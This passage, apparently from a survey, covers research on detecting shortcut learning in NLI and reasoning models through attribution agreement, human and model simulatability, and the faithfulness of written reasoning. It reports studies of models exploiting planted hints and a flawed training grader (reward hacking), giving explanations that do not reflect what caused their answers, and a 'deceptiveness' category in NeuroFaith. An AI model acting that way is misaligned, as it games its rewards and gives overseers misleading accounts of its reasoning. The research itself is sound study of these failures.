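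The attribution penalties raised agreement most clearly for gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, and less for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. In one case, a model trained with all the objectives together on a strong patch shortcut relied less on the patch, and its attributions moved towards the item. But all six attribution methods became less faithful on a test that altered parts of the image. Dembinsky and colleagues think the attributions changed more than the model's behaviour did, which hid some of its remaining reliance on the patch.

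### Why agreement is weaker evidence after training

Dembinsky and colleagues relate their results to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Training models for agreement makes agreement weaker evidence about shortcuts, because the training also raises the scores of models that keep their shortcuts.

In the earlier example, 18 of the 20 shortcut decisions and 8 of the other 80 showed a mismatch, so 69% of mismatches were shortcuts. Suppose training makes the attributions look more human without changing any decision, and only 2 of the shortcut decisions still show a mismatch. If the other 80 are unchanged, 2 of the 10 remaining mismatches are shortcuts. That is 20%, the same as the share among all decisions, so a mismatch no longer helps identify shortcuts. The model relies on shortcuts as often as before, even though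 the number of mismatches has fallen from 26 to 10.

For the same reason, the training experiments can't show whether agreement is informative in a model that was never trained for it. They do show that high agreement doesn't prove such training worked, because training can raise agreement without stopping the model from using shortcuts. Measuring agreement with a different attribution method helps, as it did for Ferreira and colleagues, but integrated gradients would be a poor choice after a gradient-based penalty because its scores shift along with the ones that training targeted. A test like HANS avoids this problem because it uses only the model's answers.

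## Asking people to predict the model's answers

HANS exposes shortcuts through a model's answers alone, but someone has to suspect the shortcut first. Another approach is to ask people to predict a model's answers and then examine the inputs where they were wrong. This doesn't require people or an attribution method to score individual words. If people repeatedly make wrong predictions on the same kind of input, the model may be relying on a cue they didn't think of.

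Suppose a model labels this pair a contradiction:

- **Premise:** "A man is riding a bicycle."
- **Hypothesis:** "The man is sleeping, not riding."

The answer comes with the explanation that nobody can ride a bicycle while asleep, so a reader concludes that the model relied on the meaning of "sleeping". An experimenter then changes the premise to "A man is asleep on a bench beside his bicycle". The reader now predicts entailment, but the model again answers contradiction.

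The surprising answer shows that the model did not use "sleeping" as the reader thought, but it doesn't show what the model used instead. The model might treat "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction, as the SNLI data would encourage, or it might be reacting to "not". A second edit, "The man is sleeping instead of riding", can separate these possibilities because it keeps the meaning but removes "not". If the model now answers entailment, it had probably relied on "not".

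Predictions can also reveal shortcuts that word scores miss, such as counting shared words in the pair about the judge and the lawyer.

A reader who knows nothing about a model will usually predict that it gives the right answer. The reader is then surprised only by the model's errors, which a developer can find with a labelled test set alone. Predictions are more useful when readers have learned something about the model, from an explanation or from its earlier answers, and apply it to new inputs.

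### Measuring how well people predict a model

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model *simulatable* when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Accuracy here means agreement with the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. To find out how much an explanation helps, researchers measure accuracy with and without it:

$$\text{simulatability gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

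If readers predict 62 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 70 with them, the gain is 8 percentage points. The same gain is harder to achieve when readers already get 90 right, so *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) divides the gain by the room for improvement, $1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$. In the example, this gives 8/38, or 21%. A negative value means the explanations misled readers.

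Two tests are common. In *forward simulation*, people predict the model's answer to a new input. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input and the model's answer, then predict its answer to an edited version of the input, as in the bicycle example.

### An experiment with students

Hase and Bansal ran both tests with 32 undergraduates, who made 2,166 predictions. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. The forward test had four steps:

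1. Participants studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's answers.
2. They predicted the model's answers to 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the answers to the same new inputs again.

The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so a participant who always predicted the correct label would have scored 50%. Without explanations, participants averaged 62.7% on reviews and 70.7% on incomes across both tests.

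None of the five kinds of explanation produced a significant gain on the reviews, where the estimates ranged from −1.9 to 3.8 points. On the income data, LIME raised people's accuracy by 11.3 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, explanations that pointed to a similar known example raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. These were the only two significant results among 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. But the margins of error were mostly around ten points, so the experiment could also have missed useful gains.

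Memory may also have limited the gains, because participants could not look back at the 16 examples while predicting. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) deals with this in a later human study by alternating between learning and testing.

In one example, the explanation left people unprepared for the model's answer to an edited review. The model rated the original, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", positive. When "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were replaced with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid", its answer changed to negative. After seeing explanations, participants got only 7 of 13 predictions right. LIME had given each word it listed a weight below 0.04, so participants had no sign that these three changes would matter. Their wrong predictions therefore reflect the explanation as much as the model. The edit also produced "devoid events", which no reviewer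 would write, so the model's answer may be weak evidence of how it handles normal reviews.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's answer. Higher ratings did not reliably go with more accurate predictions. On reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 points.

### Predicting language models from their own explanations

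Large language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, and people can use those explanations to predict the model's answers to other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-4. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it said that it isn't.

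To measure how often this happens, the researchers had language models write follow-up questions for each explanation. People then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied. If $C^*$ is the set of follow-up questions with an implied answer, $h(x')$ is that answer for question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ is what the model answered, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of questions in } C^* \text{ for which } h(x') = o_{x'}}{|C^*|}$$

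On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require combining several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. So roughly one answer in five differed from what the explanation led people to expect.

Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people predicted the models' answers without explanations, so the explanations may account for only part of people's success. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so somebody who knew all the right answers could have predicted about 76% of the models' answers to those questions without reading any explanation. The explanations clearly influenced people's judgements, however. When the researchers made the models justify the answer they had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

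An answer can also surprise people because the model's factual beliefs differ from theirs. If a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, people will predict that it answers yes when asked whether pigs can. A model that doesn't class pigs as omnivores will answer no, which is consistent with its explanation. The surprise then comes from a gap in the model's knowledge rather than from a shortcut.

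Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.02), although different people's ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. Explanations that people find plausible are therefore no more likely to help them predict the model's answers.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to edited StrategyQA questions, first without and then with the model's explanations. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be chance with about 700 predictions in each round. But the explanations made the volunteers much more confident, raising their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

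Accuracy depended far more on the kind of edit. When the edit changed a word like "all" to "some", people predicted 82% of the answers even without an explanation. When it reversed an assumption behind the question, they predicted 36% without an explanation and 40% with one. Both figures are worse than chance, which suggests that people's expectations were systematically wrong. This pattern would be worth examining for a shortcut, but it may also have another cause, because some of these questions hardly have an answer. One example is whether the president of France would visit Berlin if France had a president instead of a king.

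### What people expect after seeing one answer

People also form expectations from a model's answers alone. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of people doing this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and then revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks.

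For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate at all. When they did, the changes followed a pattern regular enough for a BERT model to learn. Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's predictions of people's beliefs to evaluate eight language models. If $b$ is the belief that a model will answer a question correctly, and $y$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the score for that question is

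$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1 - y)(1 - b)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much the model's wrong answers count. It corresponds to a person who uses the model only when their confidence $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 50% for $\alpha = 1$ and 99% for $\alpha = 99$. Dividing the average by its highest possible value gives a score between 0 and 1.

| Model | Person who needs 50% confidence | Person who needs 99% confidence |
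|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50% level and worst at the 99% level. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

However, the differences at 99% are very small. With $\alpha = 99$, nearly all the weight is on the questions a model gets wrong, so the score is roughly how much people doubted the model on those questions. This was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. People were overconfident about both models, giving their wrong answers about a 60% chance of being right on average. The ranking depends on a difference of one percentage point in BERT's estimates of people's beliefs, which is weak evidence that larger models are worse.

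Some individual failures are more informative. Llama-2 correctly tracked football players' positions through a series of swaps, which made people more confident that it would solve a very similar problem, but it got that one wrong. A person who solved the first problem would probably have a method that also worked for the second. The model may have solved the first differently, perhaps through a shortcut, or it may have made a random slip on the second. Testing it on many variations of the names and swaps would help distinguish between these explanations.

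This fits the assumption that people don't normally expect models to use spurious cues, since they seem to treat a right answer as a sign of a general ability. But the survey had no questions about shortcuts. It also used models that are now several generations old, and Vafa and colleagues note that people's expectations may change as they learn more about what models can do.

### Language models in place of people

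Collecting human predictions is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a second language model, called a *simulator*, to predict the first model's answers. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compared an earlier kind of trained predictor with human results, including those of Hase and Bansal. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about what StrategyQA explanations implied nearly as well as people agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people, and 0.50 between people).

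When predicting the answers themselves in Hong and Roth's January experiment, the language model and the volunteers made the same yes/no prediction only about 60% of the time. Explanations improved the volunteers' accuracy by two points, but the stronger simulator's by about 15 points and the weaker one's by about 31, averaged over the kinds of question and explanation. A gain measured with a simulator can therefore greatly overstate how much an explanation would help people.

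Comparing a model's answers with simulators' predictions can still reveal unexpected behavior. Mayne and colleagues used five language models to predict the answers of 18 models, including some of the five, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as patients who differed in one or two characteristics. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the genders, it swerved, which none of the five simulators had predicted. The two answers suggest that gender mattered more than the stated principle.

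One such pair could arise by chance, because Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer per input, and language models can answer the same input differently on different runs (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). An experimenter would have to run both versions several times to rule this out.

Across the models, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. Most of these failures did not point to a hidden bias. In the income prediction task, they were about 1.4 times as likely when the two cases differed in education, but no more likely when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant information, which would mean that most of the wrong predictions are not signs of a shortcut.

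Overall, the explanations raised the simulators' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. But a simulator can also predict well without learning anything about the model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave simulators only a description of a classification task and the class names, with no explanations and none of the model's answers. The model was wrong on half of the test inputs, so always giving the correct label would score 50%, but the simulators scored above 70% on several datasets.

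Adding explanations changed few predictions. Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators mostly take the shortcut of solving the task themselves, but note that this does not prove the simulators ignore the explanations. Explicitly telling the simulators to imitate the model generally lowered their scores.

Replacing class names with labels like "Class_0" prevents a simulator from solving the task directly, but it lets an explanation score well just by giving away the class names. Poché and colleagues tried a trivial explanation that only revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon". It beat every real method of the same kind, even though it contained no information about how the model decides.

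A similar problem affects *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), which used GPT-5-mini to predict how three smaller models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Seeing the models' step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. Seeing the single most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, but seeing the most influential word changed it by only −1.1 to 0.6 points. The word result is evidence against methods that depend on word scores, at least on this task.

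The researchers then gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the gain therefore required no information specific to Llama, probably because the reasoning helped GPT-5-mini answer the question. Hong and Roth leave open how closely such results match what people would predict.

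The biggest problem for finding shortcuts is that the simulator may have the same shortcut as the model. A model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction mislabels the pair about the shop that is closed on Sundays. A person would predict entailment and notice the error, but a simulator that treats "not" the same way will predict contradiction. This matches the model's answer, so it counts as a success and nobody examines the pair. A simulator is therefore less likely to reveal a shortcut that many models share.

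The scores above 70% show that simulators can share a model's errors. Even a simulator that predicts every answer the model got right must also match 40% of the model's errors to reach 70%, and these simulators had seen none of the model's answers. Some of the matches may be cases where the dataset's label was wrong and both models were right, so they don't prove that the models share shortcuts. Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulators, but this helps only if at least one of them lacks the shortcut. Three of the four they tested agreed with each other on about 85% of their predictions. Having people predict a sample of the same answers would be a better check, although people who already expect the model to react to "not" won't be surprised by its answer either.

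## Models that write out their reasoning

Word scores can't show whether a model read "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" carefully or only counted the words they share. A language model's written reasoning could show this. If the model writes that the caller is different in the two sentences, a person can compare this with the reasoning they expected, without an attribution method.

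The reasoning a model writes out may not show what caused its answer. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer can influence it, because the model continues from that text, but an explanation written afterward can't. In either case, models learn from human writing what good reasoning looks like, so they may produce the expected text even when a shortcut determined the answer.

### What models wrote when they took an NLI shortcut

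Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight language models of the time on NLI pairs with six kinds of shortcut. Three were the overlap heuristics from HANS. For the other three, they altered 3,000 MultiNLI pairs in ways meant to leave the right label unchanged:

- **Negation:** they added a true statement to the hypothesis, such as "and green is not red".
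- **Position:** they added a phrase such as "and red is red" five times at the start or end of a text.
- **Style:** they rewrote the premise in biblical English.

This collection is called Shortcut Suite. The models gave either a label alone or a step-by-step analysis followed by a label. The table shows accuracy on the HANS pairs for the constituent heuristic, such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept". The LLaMA3-70B results come from a later addition to the study.

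| Model | Entailment, label only | Entailment, with steps | Non-entailment, label only | Non-entailment, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% | 96.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 77.9% | 74.9% | 47.2% | 58.9% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 95.9% | 53.9% | 0.8% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 83.9% | 48.5% | 11.1% | 71.6% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that writing out steps notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, and give LLaMA2-13B's gain of 40.9 points on non-entailment pairs as an example. But the same model lost 42 points on entailment pairs, so its average stayed at about 48%, no better than guessing. With the steps, it no longer answered "entailment" for nearly every pair, but it didn't get better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. The steps did help GPT-4 do this, as it improved on non-entailment pairs and lost almost nothing on entailment pairs. The effect still depended on the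 heuristic, and GPT-4's accuracy on non-entailment pairs for the subsequence heuristic fell from 73.5% to 61.3%.

Adding a negated statement lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3% when it gave only a label, and from 81.3% to 58.3% when it wrote out steps. The model also answered "contradiction" more often, as it would if it relied on the negation shortcut. But some of the errors may have other causes. One of the added statements is "and history never change", which is ungrammatical and not obviously true. A strict reader might also answer "neutral" because the premise doesn't mention colours or history.

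Sometimes the written reasoning makes the shortcut easy to see. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro wrote that the two statements were "syntactically identical" and answered entailment. A reader would expect the reasoning to mention the manager, and the omission suggests that the model used the subsequence heuristic.

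Other errors are harder to interpret. For the premise "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers", a model wrote that some doctors believed that the managers introduced the bankers. It then concluded that the managers did introduce them. The text doesn't show whether the misreading caused the answer. The model may instead have favoured entailment because the hypothesis appears word for word in the premise, and the misreading may only have made that answer look reasonable.

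These examples all come from wrong answers. Shortcuts are harder to notice when the answer is right. If a model wrote that "Tourists helped the lawyer" restates part of "Angry tourists helped the lawyer", most readers would accept the explanation, even if the model applies the same rule to the manager and the professor.

Yuan and colleagues also checked automatically whether the reasoning contradicted itself. They used a separate natural language inference (NLI) model to compare every pair of steps, and counted a response as inconsistent if any pair had a probability of contradiction above one third. By this measure, most models were inconsistent in more than half of their responses.

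However, the consistency check seems unreliable. On the non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap, GPT-4 got every answer right, but only 11.3% of its responses counted as consistent. A good analysis of such a pair might restate the premise in one step and the hypothesis in another, and the checker could wrongly count the conflict between them as a flaw in the reasoning. The checker may also use NLI shortcuts itself.

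All of these models are now several generations old. The newer models in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's word-removal tests, including the reasoning model Grok 4.7, did well on intact pairs without the usual cues. But Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not use HANS or examine what the models wrote, so their results don't show how often a current model takes an overlap shortcut or whether its reasoning would reveal it.

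### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

A reader who wants to use written reasoning as evidence has to work out which parts of it influenced what came later. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can do this. They used 15 school mathematics problems, not NLI, and reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which both solved all of the problems.

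They treated each sentence as a step and established dependence by experiment:

1. Choose a target sentence and delete one earlier sentence, leaving everything else before the target in place.
2. Have the model write the target sentence again, always choosing its most probable next word so that chance plays no part.
3. Have another language model rate from 0 to 10 how similar the new sentence is to the original. A rating of 2 or below means that the target depended on the deleted sentence, and 8 or above means that it did not. Levy and colleagues left out the cases in between.

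In symbols, let $R$ be the problem and all the reasoning before the target, $R_{-c}$ the same text without sentence $c$, and $M(R)$ the sentence that the model writes after $R$. The target depends on sentence $c$ if

$$M(R_{-c}) \neq M(R)$$

where $\neq$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The sentence just before the target can't be tested, because the model would simply write it again.

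Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Every question asked which of four earlier sentences a target sentence depended on, and exactly one was correct. Participants also saw how the target would begin if the correct sentence were missing. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but this majority answer was right only 40% of the time.

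Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is worse than guessing, so their expectations misled them. But each model had only about 25 questions, so the difference may partly reflect which sentences happened to be chosen.

One question shows why the task is hard. In a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model began a different sentence about what to find first. A natural but wrong choice is the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint.

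This definition of dependence can miss information that the model uses. In the example, deleting the sentence about the sprint length makes little difference because the length is also in the problem, and the model may have used it from there. People who chose that sentence may therefore have been right about which information mattered, even though they were wrong about which deletion would change the text. The experiment also did not test whether deleting a sentence changes the final answer, and a sentence can affect what the model writes next without affecting that answer.

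The result is still a problem for judging reasoning by human expectation. The models solved these problems without a planted shortcut, yet people's expectations about the steps were usually wrong. If such mismatches are common without a shortcut, a mismatch is weak evidence of one. The experiment doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary use, because Levy and colleagues chose sentences to make four-option questions. It also doesn't show that people miss bad arguments, since a reader who doesn't know which step influenced which can still see that the sentences about the manager and the professor are not identical.

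### Comparing explanations with what produced the answer

Admoni and colleagues look for a gap between a model's answer and its explanation without asking people what they expect. They score how much each word of a question influenced the answer and how much it influenced the explanation that followed. They correlate the two rankings and call the correlation *self-consistency*. Their dataset contains about 85,000 answers from two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and five explanations for each answer. The questions are multiple-choice, and none are NLI.

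In one example, a model chose "windy" for a question about sailing, influenced most by the words "sails" and "windy". An explanation that the wind fills the sails had a rank correlation of 0.25 with the answer, while another explanation of the same answer, which emphasised calm seas, had a correlation of 0.08.

Average correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.22 across models and datasets when LIME produced the scores, and from 0.39 to 0.46 with a version of integrated gradients. They were about the same for right and wrong answers. Three annotators nevertheless gave a small sample of the explanations an average plausibility rating of 2.92 out of 3. So explanations can sound plausible to people even when the words that influenced them differ from the words that influenced the answer.

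Low self-consistency doesn't prove that an explanation is misleading, because a full sentence may need words from the question that had no effect on the model's choice. High self-consistency doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because if "not" determined both the model's answer and its explanation, the two would agree well.

The scores also depend heavily on the attribution method. LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same one of the five explanations as most consistent only about 20% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. Admoni and colleagues trained models to give higher-scoring explanations. Scores rose under the attribution method used in training, but the gains mostly did not carry over to other methods.

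Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, compare explanations with a model's internal states instead. They mainly use questions that require two facts, such as the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*. To answer "Sweden" in the expected way, a model first has to identify Ingmar Bergman, whom they call the *bridge*. The method has three steps:

1. A second language model reads the explanation and picks out the bridge it names.
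2. The researchers take internal states from the model as it processes the question, insert them into a new prompt that asks what they represent, and record the model's reply. They do this for several layers.
3. They count the explanation as faithful if the named bridge appears in at least one of these replies.

They then sort right answers into five categories. The table shows how often each category occurred for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, with sizes given in billions of parameters.

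| Category | Bridge named in the explanation | Bridge found in the internal states | 2B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut learning | Wrong or none | Neither the named nor the right one | 27.8% | 12.8% |
| Deceptiveness or hallucination | Wrong or none | The right one | 6.1% | 3.1% |
| Explainer parrot | Right | Not the right one | 17.7% | 15.3% |
| Alternative pathway | Wrong | The named one | 8.1% | 6.4% |
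| Reliable oracle | Right | The right one | 40.3% | 62.4% |

In an example of the "shortcut learning" category, a model correctly answers "France" but names the wrong director, Alain Resnais, and its internal states show no sign of him. Bhan and colleagues think the model linked the film directly to the country.

A reader who knows the right director would notice this error but could not tell an "explainer parrot" from a "reliable oracle", because both explanations name the right bridge. In the larger model, about a fifth of the explanations that named the right bridge were in the parrot category (15.3 out of 77.7). Some of these answers may have come from a direct link, with a textbook explanation added afterwards, and the "shortcut learning" category would miss those.

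The category could also be too large, because Bhan and colleagues search only some layers at one position in the text, and a model may have identified the bridge somewhere else. Finding the bridge also doesn't prove that the model used it. For classifying news articles and contract clauses, they test use more directly by removing a concept from the model's internal states and measuring whether its confidence changes.

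### Defining a shortcut by removing the cue

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, define shortcut reasoning by what happens to the answer when the shortcut is no longer available. They studied mathematics and code problems, using three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters and three kinds of shortcut:

- **Explicit hint:** the prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain value, which is the right one.
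- **Implicit hint:** the right answer appears without comment, for example as the number of the question. The models learn to use it in training.
- **Reward bias:** the program that grades answers during training has a flaw. In mathematics, it accepts any answer divisible by 5.

For both kinds of hint, a response counts as shortcut reasoning if the answer is right with the hint but wrong once the experimenters remove it, however convincing the reasoning looks. Suppose a model writes a flawless derivation of 42 when the question is number 42. If it can't get 42 when the question has a different number, the derivation probably didn't produce the answer.

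This criterion can still misclassify responses. The problems were hard for the models, so a model might solve one properly with the hint present and fail without it by chance. A model might also copy the hint on a problem it could have solved anyway, and then it would give the same answer without the hint.

For reward bias, the researchers keep the model's input the same and grade the same answer again without the flaw in the reward. A wrong answer that is divisible by 5 only by chance would therefore count as a shortcut.

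Removing a cue requires knowing what it is. To detect shortcuts without that knowledge, Zhang and colleagues measure how early a model settles on an answer. They stop the reasoning after each step, force the model to answer, and look at the probabilities $p_i$ of the possible next tokens. Their confidence score is the negative entropy of these probabilities:

$$C = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The score $C$ is about −0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, and rises to about −0.10 when one has a probability of 0.98 and the other 0.02. The method, ConfLens, plots $C$ over the course of the reasoning and flags responses with a large area under the curve, which means the model was confident early on. ConfLens doesn't require the right answer to do this.

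Zhang and colleagues compared ConfLens with GPT-4o, which checked the reasoning for mistakes, inconsistencies or signs of deception. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three models.

| Task and shortcut | GPT-4o reading the text | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, explicit hint | 0.63–0.66 | 0.73–0.79 |
| Mathematics, implicit hint | 0.59–0.62 | 0.89–0.90 |
| Mathematics, reward bias | 0.60–0.62 | 0.88–0.95 |
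| Code, explicit hint | 0.59–0.63 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Code, implicit hint | 0.22–0.38 | 0.71–0.75 |
| Code, reward bias | 0.38–0.52 | 0.73–0.80 |

ConfLens did better in every setting, though only slightly for explicit hints in code. The comparison favours it somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues chose its threshold to maximise F1 on separate examples. F1 can also be fairly high without any real detection. If half of the responses were shortcuts, flagging every response would score 0.67, higher than GPT-4o scored in any setting.

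The text also misled reward models, which developers train to rate responses roughly as people would. Zhang and colleagues gave two reward models right and wrong answers, some reached with hints and some without. Among the mathematics responses that the reward models accepted, the share with right answers was 9.4 percentage points higher than the share with faithful reasoning. The reward models therefore accepted some right answers that depended on the hint.

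A model may become confident early because the problem is easy, so early confidence doesn't prove that it used a shortcut. This could be a serious limitation in NLI, where a model that interprets both sentences correctly may reach the label before it writes anything. Zhang et al., Levy et al., Admoni et al. and Bhan et al. did not test NLI, so the only direct evidence here about written reasoning and NLI shortcuts comes from the older models in Shortcut Suite.

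The causal criterion could be applied to NLI, but many NLI cues are harder to remove than a professor's hint. Deleting "not" from the hypothesis about the bamboo seller changes the sentence's meaning, so the right label may change too. An experimenter can instead reword the sentence to avoid the negation, or add a cue that should not affect the right label, as Yuan and colleagues did with "and green is not red". If a model's answer changes from entailment to contradiction after that addition, the added words caused the change, even if the model writes down other reasons.
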